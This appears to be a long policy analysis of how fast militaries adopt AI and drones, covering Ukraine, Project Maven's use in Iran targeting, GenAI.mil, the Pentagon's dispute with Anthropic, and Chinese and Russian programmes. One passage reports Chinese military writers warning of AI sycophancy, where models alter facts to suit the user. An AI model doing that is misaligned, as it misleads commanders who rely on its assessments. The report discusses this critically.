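Fast approval has not produced fully autonomous drones. Most drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. AI on some of them can recognise and classify targets. Others have terminal guidance, which keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Some can also navigate without GPS by comparing the ground with stored images or tracking their own movements.

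Target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation have become cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. But American weapons have had these functions for decades, and Steckler considers the low price and large scale the real change. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other, are still immature and have at least one pilot in control. In January 2026 The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated", even though his company would benefit from enthusiasm about autonomy.

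Ukraine is fighting for its survival and wants to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous machines, partly because it has fewer people than Russia, but the war had not been enough to solve the technical problem of full autonomy. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, full autonomy was still an aspiration in 2025, and people remained critical to decisions about attacks. As of August 2026, every unmanned system in Ukraine still needed at least one human pilot, and many needed a crew.

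War also gives engineers a reason to choose simpler answers. Autonomy is one way to protect a drone from jamming. Another is to connect the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. Ukrainian units use a growing number of these drones. Senior Ukrainian officials at first resisted FPV drones, and later the fibre-optic ones, because they thought the drones looked too primitive. They gave way only when front-line troops needed them to avoid losing more ground.

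Ukraine therefore still needs many pilots. It trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and was recruiting more. One analyst estimates that at least 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Because training a pilot takes months, a drone approved in two weeks may reach a unit well before anyone there can use it properly. US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions.

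### Factories and components

Ukraine's drone industry grew from several dozen manufacturers in 2022 to more than 900 companies, which now deliver hundreds of thousands of systems a month, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group. This is strong evidence that a war can expand production. But the expansion took years and relied heavily on cheap Chinese parts. The institute says Ukraine still depends on hostile supply chains, though it thinks allies could help solve this.

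The same growth would be harder for the United States. Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the US commercial drone market, and the country depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. American weapons makers face limits on using Chinese components, and one drone manufacturer said this made production "literally 100 times more expensive", though that is probably an extreme case. Wages are a clearer disadvantage. A Ukrainian drone and electronics company told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

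More money cannot quickly create new suppliers. Some parts for uncrewed ships have only two or three makers in the world. The shipbuilders also compete with AI data centres, which use the same Caterpillar engines in their generators. An emergency order could let the Navy get its engines first, but it would not immediately increase the number Caterpillar can make.

Peacetime buying leaves factories small. C.Q. Brown, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in June 2026 that munitions orders fluctuate and are enough to maintain the stockpile but not to fight a war. He wants multiyear contracts with a guaranteed minimum, to give companies a reason to keep their capacity (reported by The Cipher Brief). Raytheon is now raising production of the Tomahawk cruise missile under a seven-year, $22.9 billion deal, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Raytheon delivers 10,000th Tomahawk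 to U.S. Navy, speeds up production* (2026). The missile entered service in the 1980s, so the task is mainly to build more of a familiar weapon.

LUCAS shows that a cheap drone can still be far from mass production. Central Command had received about 1,300 attack drones by early November 2026, or roughly 130 a month, and some of them may have been other models. The newsletter article *LUCAS* recommends buying 150,000 drones of about this size in three years, which would require nearly 4,200 a month, or 32 times as many. To speed up production, the Pentagon was paying a robotics company $9 million in November to prove that it could build LUCAS drones in small portable factories, according to *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026).

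### The F-16s for Ukraine

The transfer of F-16 fighters to Ukraine shows how long training and support can take on their own. The F-16 had been in service for more than four decades, so nobody had to design it, prove that it worked or build a new factory.

The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16s, and some of Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived 15 months later, in August 2024. Steckler writes that Ukraine then needed several more months before it could fly them consistently and see real effects on the battlefield, and that there were crashes linked to pilot error during that time.

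Training was probably not the only cause. Ukraine also needed mechanics, spare parts and protected airfields, and the countries supplying the jets were not fighting for their own survival, so they could take longer than Ukraine wanted. Even so, a year and a half is a long time for an experienced air force to start using a finished aircraft during a major war.

### Why cutting the paperwork is not enough

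A simple model shows how much time a force can save by speeding up only some stages. The numbers are invented, though the total is close to GAO's average for major American programmes. All times are in years, and each stage starts when the previous one ends.

| Stage | Peacetime | Three stages cut by 90% | Other two also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Budget | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
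| Development | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Testing | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Training and doctrine | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12 | 7.5 | 4 |

Requirements, budget and testing take five of the twelve years. Cutting them by 90 percent saves four and a half years, but abolishing them would save only another six months, because development and training would still take seven years. After the 90 percent cut, development takes more than half of the remaining seven and a half years, so leaders who want to go much faster have to shorten it.

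A force can also overlap the stages. If crews start training when development begins, those two stages together take four years instead of seven, and the total falls from 7.5 to 4.5 years without any faster engineering. Shortening the training would then save no time, because development takes longer. But crews would be learning on an unfinished design, and some of what they learn may turn out to be wrong.

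The slowest stage differs between technologies. If a company already sells an AI program that does the job, development might take only a few months, and most of the remaining delay would come from training and doctrine. For an autonomous drone that can find its own targets under jamming, development could remain the slowest stage even in total war.

The model covers only the time until the first units are ready. Equipping a whole force takes longer, depending on factory output. At 130 drones a month, the first squadron may have its equipment within weeks, but building the 150,000 drones recommended in the newsletter would take 96 years.

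### Which barriers give way

Steckler expects political resistance to fall first if the United States enters a total war with an equally strong country, and bureaucratic delays to fall soon after. He thinks military culture would remain an obstacle for a while, and that component shortages would last longest. Ukraine's experience largely supports this forecast.

The table rates how much each barrier weakens in peace, limited war and total war. The evidence appears in the same order. The ratings for total war are the least certain for the United States, because they rest mostly on evidence from Ukraine and World War II.

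| Barrier | Peace | Limited war | Total war | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Little, unless a senior official intervenes | Late, then mostly | Mostly | Few accelerated programmes, with the F-117 an exception; MRAP; Ukraine's requirements set in weeks or months |
| Budgets and politics | Little | Mostly, once leaders agree | Mostly | Replicator's late funding; the special MRAP fund; the War Production Board |
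| Testing and approval | Partly | Partly | Mostly, for cheap systems | The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office; MRAP tests during production; Ukraine's two-week approvals |
| Technical limits | Little | Little | Partly | The F-117's reliance on existing components; MRAP's reliance on existing designs; the B-29, and Ukraine's continued need for pilots |
| Factories and components | Little | Slowly | Partly, over years | Unsteady orders for munitions; output of LUCAS; Ukraine's 900 companies and their Chinese parts |
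| Training and doctrine | Little | Slowly | Partly | Apache helicopters and Shadow drones; counterinsurgency doctrine; Ukraine's F-16s and drone pilots |
| Human approval of strikes | No wartime evidence | Depends on commanders' rules | Little so far | None; waits of five minutes in Iraq and up to an hour in Afghanistan; human decisions about attacks in Ukraine |

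## How the US military has taken up AI since 2017

If war speeds up some stages of adoption more than others, AI software that people use at a desk should spread faster than autonomous drones, and war should speed its spread further. The best public test of both predictions is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. In 2026, American forces used it to choose targets in Iran.

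### Project Maven before the Iran war

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Jack Shanahan, who later ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, led the project. Engineers trained image-recognition models to mark people, vehicles and buildings, and analysts checked the results. By December, a unit in the Middle East was using the first models.

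Maven could start this quickly because it fitted into existing work. Analysts were already watching video from drones, so nobody had to design an aircraft or create a new speciality.

Google supplied some of the early image recognition for Project Maven. In spring 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and in June Google said it would not renew its contract. Other contractors continued the work. One of them, the data-analysis company Palantir, built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps staff choose and assign targets. Most officials now use "Maven" to mean this platform.

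Maven then ran into the kind of trouble that had slowed the MQ-8C Fire Scout when that aircraft left its rapid track. In 2022 the Pentagon began dividing Maven between permanent organisations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, was to take most of the image recognition. That October, more than five years after Maven's launch, an official said Congress had stymied the move (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

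By January 2026 about 50,000 people were using the platform. That was less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's three million staff, though most staff have no need for targeting software. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the number of users in September at a conference.

Palantir had meanwhile added large language models to the platform, including Anthropic's Claude. These models can search and summarise reports and help operators through the steps of preparing a target, whereas the older image recognition finds objects in pictures. Steckler notes that the US military reportedly also used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though it is unclear how.

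### What the targeting figures measure

Since the American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026, officials and journalists have published several striking figures about Maven's speed.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 a day | Targets processed before image recognition | An NGA official, cited by Steckler |
| 1,000 a day | Targets processed with image recognition | The same official |
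| 5,000 a day | Targets processed after Palantir added Claude | The same official |
| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets that Maven generated and ranked with Claude's help | *The Washington Post*, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck, or strikes, depending on the account | The Pentagon |

The first three figures come from an official whose agency runs part of Maven. They describe how many targets staff could process, not how many the military attacked. The campaign's 13,000 strikes average about 342 a day, roughly a third of the rate the official gave for image recognition alone and a fifteenth of the rate with Claude. Even the first day's 1,000 targets only matched the rate for image recognition alone.

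The counts may not be fully comparable, because staff may process a target more than once and aircraft may need several strikes to destroy it. If they are roughly comparable, finding targets did not limit the campaign on most days, and aircraft, munitions and commanders' decisions probably mattered more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the same conference that the military was good at using AI for tactical tasks but had not connected it to the supply chains needed to keep up such a pace for months.

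None of the figures measures accuracy. If, for example, 2 percent of proposed targets are mistakes, staff who process 100 targets a day will pass on two mistakes, and staff who process 5,000 will pass on 100, unless someone catches them. If the number of checkers stays the same, they have a fiftieth of the time for each target. The number of Maven users roughly doubled during 2026, so each target may have received more attention than that. But the published figures don't show how many people checked targets, how many targets they rejected or how many strikes hit the wrong target.

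The figures are also weak evidence of whether the campaign succeeded. Steckler argues that faster targeting has brought neither strategic success in Iran nor a new way of fighting, and compares the strike count to American counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. His comparison is a fair warning about the numbers but a weaker criticism of the software, which could work perfectly in a campaign with poorly chosen aims.

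### Maven's spread during the war

Maven had more than 100,000 users by September, twice as many as in January. Mazol attributed the growth to the war. He said that everyone who saw what the software could do wanted it, and that the Pentagon was extending it to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau.

In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg also ordered the services to make the platform a programme of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, attributes much of the year's growth to this order. The order and the war came within weeks of each other, so nobody can say how fast Maven would have spread with only one of them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

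Use of Maven has continued to grow. A wider Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and every command in the service can now use the platform (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard included Maven in its modernisation plan in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

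User counts are a weak measure of integration, since a person can open an account and carry on working as before. Whether the military has stopped using older tools is better evidence. Stanley, the military's AI chief, says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and that operators have rebuilt their procedures around the software (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). He is hardly a neutral judge, since he runs the office responsible for Maven, but a force that retires its old tools can't easily go back to them.

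It has also become harder to find out who runs the programme. In September, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon then changed the name of its AI office from the CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office. In November, Vincent found that the office's website listed only its two top officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who directed Maven. An anonymous source said Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed it. The Pentagon says the office's programmes will continue without interruption.

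### The strategy of January 2026

Maven grew in 2026 under an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. In it, the Department of War (2026) argues that adopting AI too slowly is more dangerous than using AI that is imperfectly aligned. The Department also calls for an "AI-first" force and directs officials to treat obstacles as they would in a war.

The strategy's main tool for this is the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Pentagon's research chief to waive requirements not set by law. The strategy also gives any organisation that refuses the AI office's request for data seven days to justify the refusal to the research chief. Hegseth said the Pentagon would treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

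The board can remove a duplicate security review in an afternoon, but it cannot change the two-year budget cycle, waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes, or train anyone. Its powers therefore suit existing software that runs on networks the military already has.

The strategy makes its 30-day deadline for new models a main criterion in future purchases. It also requires the office to track how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. The Pentagon will base future funding mainly on usage and mission effect. This could stop money going to software that nobody uses, but usage is much easier to measure than effect, so managers may focus on increasing log-ins.

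Seven priority projects were meant to prove that the approach works. Each has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month.

| Project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulations for developing and rehearsing AI-enabled operations |
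| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | A more active approach to deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Taken literally, Open Arsenal's goal seems unrealistic for anything a factory has to build. It could make sense for software, such as new settings for a jammer after an enemy changes its radios.

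The users who would eventually take over each project were supposed to demonstrate a first version by about 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Theirs is the only published account of the missed deadline. Some demonstrations may have been secret, and GenAI.mil was already in use before the strategy came out. But the Pentagon had announced the projects as proof of a faster pace, so it had a strong reason to publicise any success.

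An earlier warning concerned the Pentagon's move of its AI office, in August 2025, from the top level of the department into the research branch. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, former officials Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that this would mark AI as an experiment and subject it to slow administrative and budget procedures. They pointed to a programme for linking the military's command centres, which reached a first usable version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. Plumb had led the AI office, so she was defending her own former organisation.

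The surge in use during 2026 counts against their prediction. The missed demonstrations are more consistent with it, though the available evidence does not connect them to the office's move. Senior officials' enthusiasm may have mattered more than the office's position in the organisation.

### GenAI.mil and the 30-day rule

GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial AI models for ordinary office work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, more than seven years after Google's employees had pushed the company out of Maven. At the start of Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly models that the military had built or adapted itself. Mazol said in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by 22 September 2026 and about 500,000 used it nearly every day.

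Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's AI chief. This conflicts with the earlier figure of 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform. One of the officials may have used older data or counted visits instead of people. On the lower figure, 57 percent of the workforce had tried GenAI.mil within ten months and 17 percent relied on it daily. It spread much faster than any weapon in the earlier sections.

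But GenAI.mil requires very little organisational change. The military's version of ChatGPT, for example, supports unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. By April, staff had also built 100,000 AI agents, which might eventually lead to larger changes in how offices work. Stanley said in September that the department was still working out how to integrate them.

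The platform is also an early test of how fast new models reach users. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would soon join Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had put ChatGPT through months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

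This does not strictly break the 30-day rule, which concerns new models from suppliers that the Pentagon already uses. The first approval of a supplier takes longer because security staff have to examine its data centres and procedures as well as its software. They can reuse much of that work when they check a later model from the same supplier. The real test of the rule will be how soon GenAI.mil receives the next versions of Gemini and ChatGPT. Still, the security checks took most of the nearly eight months that the strategy had been in force, even with a board to remove obstacles.

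### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon never added Claude to GenAI.mil because it and Anthropic could not agree on how the military could use the model. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. The January strategy had already required officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

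The Pentagon's position is that Congress, the courts and the chain of command should set the limits on the armed forces. A supplier that adds its own limits could restrict a lawful operation without answering to voters. This is more of a practical concern with AI than with a missile, because a company that hosts or updates a model may be able to change it or cut off access, whereas a missile's maker can't take it back after delivery.

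On the other side, "lawful" covers many uses. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them, so a promise to obey existing rules would not have given Anthropic what it asked for. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is likely to fail, and companies are normally free to decline work. Anthropic's limits were also fairly narrow. People approve the strikes in Maven, so apparently neither limit would have prevented Central Command from using Claude as it did in Iran.

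Around the start of March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. This label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). At about the same time, Central Command was using Anthropic's Claude to rank wartime targets in Iran.

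Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation unlawful and called it retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider further use of Claude in its systems a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

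On 1 May, after the dispute, the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry give that count, but the news report they cite mentions seven newly cleared firms, so the eighth may be Anthropic.

Disputes with suppliers can also slow adoption, and the history of older weapons gives little guidance on them. Google left in 2018 and Anthropic was removed in 2026, but in both cases the military carried on with other companies. It now has seven or eight approved suppliers, so one company's refusal matters much less. Refusals could still matter if several companies refused the same use, or if staff had built their procedures around one model and had to check that its replacement worked as well.

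### The June 2026 memorandum

In June 2026 Trump extended much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system they depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

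The memorandum has four pillars. Adoption means making the most advanced models widely available "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial technology and customising it where it does not suit the task. Assurance covers testing, reliability and control, and accountability covers civil liberties and commanders' responsibility.

Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that no office is responsible for assurance is partly unfair. The memorandum gives the defense secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods. It also calls for a plan for an AI test range. But it provides no money for either, and the testing methods will need people to apply them when the Pentagon's Responsible AI division is already short of staff. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline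 for new models to the memorandum, but that deadline appears in the January strategy, not in the memorandum's public text.

The White House also wants to end dependence on single suppliers. The Pentagon has made more progress with AI models than with the platform that runs them. As Maven replaces older systems and spreads to more services, the military depends more on Palantir, which would be much harder to replace than any one model. Under the January strategy, programme managers must require open interfaces so that other companies can replace parts of a system. This requirement might limit the dependence if managers enforce it.

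### Accounts and drones

Maven gained at least 50,000 users in about eight months, and GenAI.mil gained 1.7 million in under ten. Replicator, which also had political backing, delivered only hundreds of drones in roughly two years. Comparing users with drones is crude, but the gap exists because a new Maven user needs only a licence, an account and some training, whereas somebody has to build, supply and repair every drone.

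The Pentagon's plans show the same difference, because they depend on careers, commanders and legislation, which a software update cannot supply. Hegseth wants the planned command for autonomous warfare, which he announced on 30 September 2026, to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets out the steps. The services were to receive orders on careers in robotics by 4 December, and the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise the new command, although according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

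Steckler expects software to face technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems too, but less severely. One physical limit has already appeared in computing power, which Mazol called one of the department's biggest challenges. The military cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres, so it needs secure ones. In September, a programme to pay for them was waiting for money from Congress. Stanley said that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". If millions of staff start running agents all day, AI software could have to wait for buildings and budgets, as other equipment does.

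### Whether Maven was fast or slow

Maven looks like a very fast adoption or a very slow one, depending on the dates chosen.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 2017 | First models in use by one unit, December 2017 | 8 months |
| Launch, April 2017 | About 50,000 users, January 2026 | Almost 9 years |
| First popular chatbots, late 2022 | Claude in use against Iran, early 2026 | Just over 3 years |
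| About 50,000 users, January 2026 | More than 100,000, September 2026 | 8 months |

The project's first use, eight months after launch, was closer to a demonstration than to fielding, because its own engineers were still improving the models alongside the unit. Ordinary staff received a dependable system sometime in the following years, but the exact date is unclear. Integration took longer and, judging by the retired systems and rebuilt procedures, was well under way only in 2026. Nine years is therefore a fairer estimate of the time from launch to routine use in a major war.

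Part of that time went on invention, as with electricity, since nobody could have added a capable language model to Maven in 2018. But invention was probably not the main cause, judging by the NGA official's figures. Image recognition, which Maven had used since its first year, raised the daily rate tenfold, and language models then raised it fivefold. The image recognition models did improve a lot in the meantime, but much of the delay still seems to have come from moving the project between organisations, connecting it to data and getting staff to rely on it. These familiar causes slowed Maven even though it was software and needed no new factory.

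Maven now has a large budget, approved networks and 100,000 people who know how to use it, so the Pentagon could give most of them a better model within weeks of approving it. Forecasters can reasonably assume that speed for new models inside Maven, but the nine years Maven took are a better guide for a new kind of system that has no users and no place in the budget.

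## How fast China, Russia and Israel adopt military AI

American officials often justify faster adoption by pointing to rivals, above all China. The pressure they feel depends partly on what a rival has fielded and partly on what they believe it has fielded. The two are hard to separate because the US publishes far more about its failed weapons programmes than China, Russia or Israel does. This makes it easy to mistakenly compare documented American delays with foreign announcements.

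### The claim that China moves twice as fast

The best-known comparison comes from Mike Griffin, who ran the Pentagon's research and engineering from 2018. That March he told a conference that the Pentagon took about 16.5 years to go from stating a need to reaching initial operational capability. Ferdinando (2018), in *Speedier Acquisition Needed to Stay Competitive, Defense Official Says*, reported that Griffin put China's time at two to three years.

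Patt and Greenwalt gave a different version in their 2021 Hudson Institute report, crediting Griffin with saying in 2018 that the United States took 16 years on average and China fewer than seven. Acquisition Talk's *China iterates twice as fast through military development and fielding cycles* (2021) quoted the passage. In 2022 the general in charge of Air Force contracting said China was getting new equipment "five to six times" faster, according to The War Zone's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official*.

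None of these accounts explains how the start dates of secret Chinese programmes were chosen. The choice of start date greatly affects the measured time, as the two countries' first stealth fighters show. The Diplomat (2022) counted from the first flight of a demonstrator. Coleman, for the F-22, and Dwyer, for the J-20, counted from earlier points and got the longer times in the table's last row.

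| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin, as reported in 2018 | 16.5 years | 2–3 years | 5.5 to 8 |
| Griffin, as quoted in 2021 | 16 years | Under 7 years | Over 2.3 |
| F-22 and J-20, from a demonstrator's first flight | Over 15 years | 6 years | About 2.5 |
| F-22 and J-20, from the start of development | About 20 years | About 15 years | About 1.3 |

It is also uncertain when a system counts as fielded. China sent its first operational J-20 to a front-line unit in March 2017 while engineers were still updating the aircraft's mission systems. The Pentagon might not have counted that as initial operational capability, although it has sometimes declared its own aircraft ready too early.

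Griffin's American figure is also high. Dwyer found that major US programmes took an average of 6.9 years from the start of formal development, a later starting point than Griffin's. If China's "fewer than seven" years were measured from the same point, the two countries would be about equal. As an example of Chinese speed, Griffin said that China had tested several dozen hypersonic vehicles in ten years, but that shows frequent demonstrations rather than quick fielding.

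There is better evidence that China revises its prototypes quickly. Its engineers produced nine visibly different versions of the J-20 fighter in the five years after its first flight, before settling on a production model in late 2015. GAO recommends a similar practice to the Pentagon. But one fighter can't show how quickly China revises prototypes on average, and it provides no evidence about AI software.

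### What the Chinese military is buying

Procurement notices are the best public evidence on AI in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that listed a contract value totaled $535.5 million, averaging about $256,000 each. Between May and December 2024 the PLA published 1,249 notices, 20 percent more than in the same months of 2023.

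Many suppliers were new to defence work. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned firms and research institutions with military ties still made up 11 of the 15 largest winners.

The PLA often wants results quickly. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of its requests for AI-related products from the same two years. Many gave suppliers only three to six months. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. None of the requests concerned a major weapon, so they should be compared with small experimental contracts in the United States, not with a new fighter. Many requests also excluded companies less than three years old.

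Since 2025 the PLA has turned to commercial language models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports that a unit in Anhui province asked in March 2025 for a cyber training system that worked with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, only two months earlier. In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths. The PLA also requested a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

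The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of such documents in the six months to October 2025. Reuters (2025) saw a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. In November 2026 two US House committees cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run both models for a command system. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) adds that the PLA had explored using several Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents.

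DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run them. A Chinese military unit can therefore install a model on a closed network without the company's help, and the company cannot withdraw it. The Pentagon, by contrast, spent months on security tests before it added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and it lost access to Claude over a contract dispute. Published weights could help the PLA adopt AI faster, though it still has to connect each model to its data and persuade people to use it.

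But a request for software is an early step towards fielding. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects had produced anything that the PLA adopted, and McFaul and Bresnick could not measure adoption either. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals, along with news reports, up to July 2025. It found units using AI to manage supplies and many reports of its use in education and simulated training, but only concepts for faster battlefield decisions and cooperation between machines. Secret programmes may have gone further, but nothing public resembles the American use of Maven against Iran.

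### The PLA's complaints about itself

Chinese military authors describe obstacles that American officers would recognise. Wang and colleagues found that they worry about a shortage of real data, especially from underwater and from complex air combat, and about commanders who do not understand AI. The PLA has also complained for years of "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

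Probasco and colleagues think this distrust of officers makes decision support especially attractive to the PLA. But an officer who cannot judge a situation may also be unable to tell whether the software has assessed it correctly. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reported that writers in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, warned in June 2026 of models that alter the facts to suit the user. Subordinates may do the same, because those who depend on a superior's favour have a reason to tell him what he wants to hear.

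Training is another problem. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) describes a Chinese article from May that said some troops could not operate their new equipment well. The article did not name any units or say how common this was. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 24* (2026) says that "box-ticking" exercises are deeply ingrained in the PLA's culture. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) also describe falsified training certificates and maintenance records. They expect the PLA to have trouble handling targets that appear during a battle, which is the task its AI projects are meant to speed up. Falsified records would make poor training data for that software.

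China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so few serving officers have seen combat. In January 2026 its government put two of the most senior officers, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, under investigation. Lim calls them the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience (*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026). The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, now consists of President Xi Jinping and a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field.

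Lim sees both the purges and the push for AI as signs that Xi distrusts his commanders, who officially remain in charge. Lim counted 45 articles in *PLA Daily* in 2018 that gave humans the final say over AI-enabled operations, and 153 in 2025. The newspaper's total AI coverage grew from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same period. The count shows what the leadership wants officers to read, but Lim does not treat it as evidence of what they believe.

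Xi's purge of the PLA could slow adoption if officers become afraid to report failed trials, or speed it up if it removes people who were obstructing it. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) notes that outside analysts disagree about whether Xi acted because of concerns about military capability or because of internal politics.

These complaints need the same caution as the procurement notices. Party newspapers criticise the troops partly to make them work harder, and Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses because most other studies emphasise strengths. Heath (2025) goes furthest, arguing in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power and is not preparing for war. The AI complaints alone support only the narrower conclusion that China, like the United States, has bad data, undertrained users and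 sceptical commanders, and that shorter contracts do not fix these problems.

### Russia's Lancet and the argument from scarcity

The case that Russia adopts military AI quickly rests mainly on the Lancet, a small attack drone made by the company ZALA and similar to the Switchblade. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) uses the Lancet to argue that scarcity made Russia adapt faster and more cheaply than richer Western forces.

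Ruzic describes three ways of adopting military AI. Western forces prioritize legal compliance, reliability and extensive testing, and typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Russia fields a rough version, learns from each attack and changes the next production run. When operators report that a Lancet has too little range or too weak a warhead, ZALA's engineers respond within weeks. China, in his account, combines Western technology with Russian speed by drawing on its commercial AI industry. He treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that no country could copy in peacetime.

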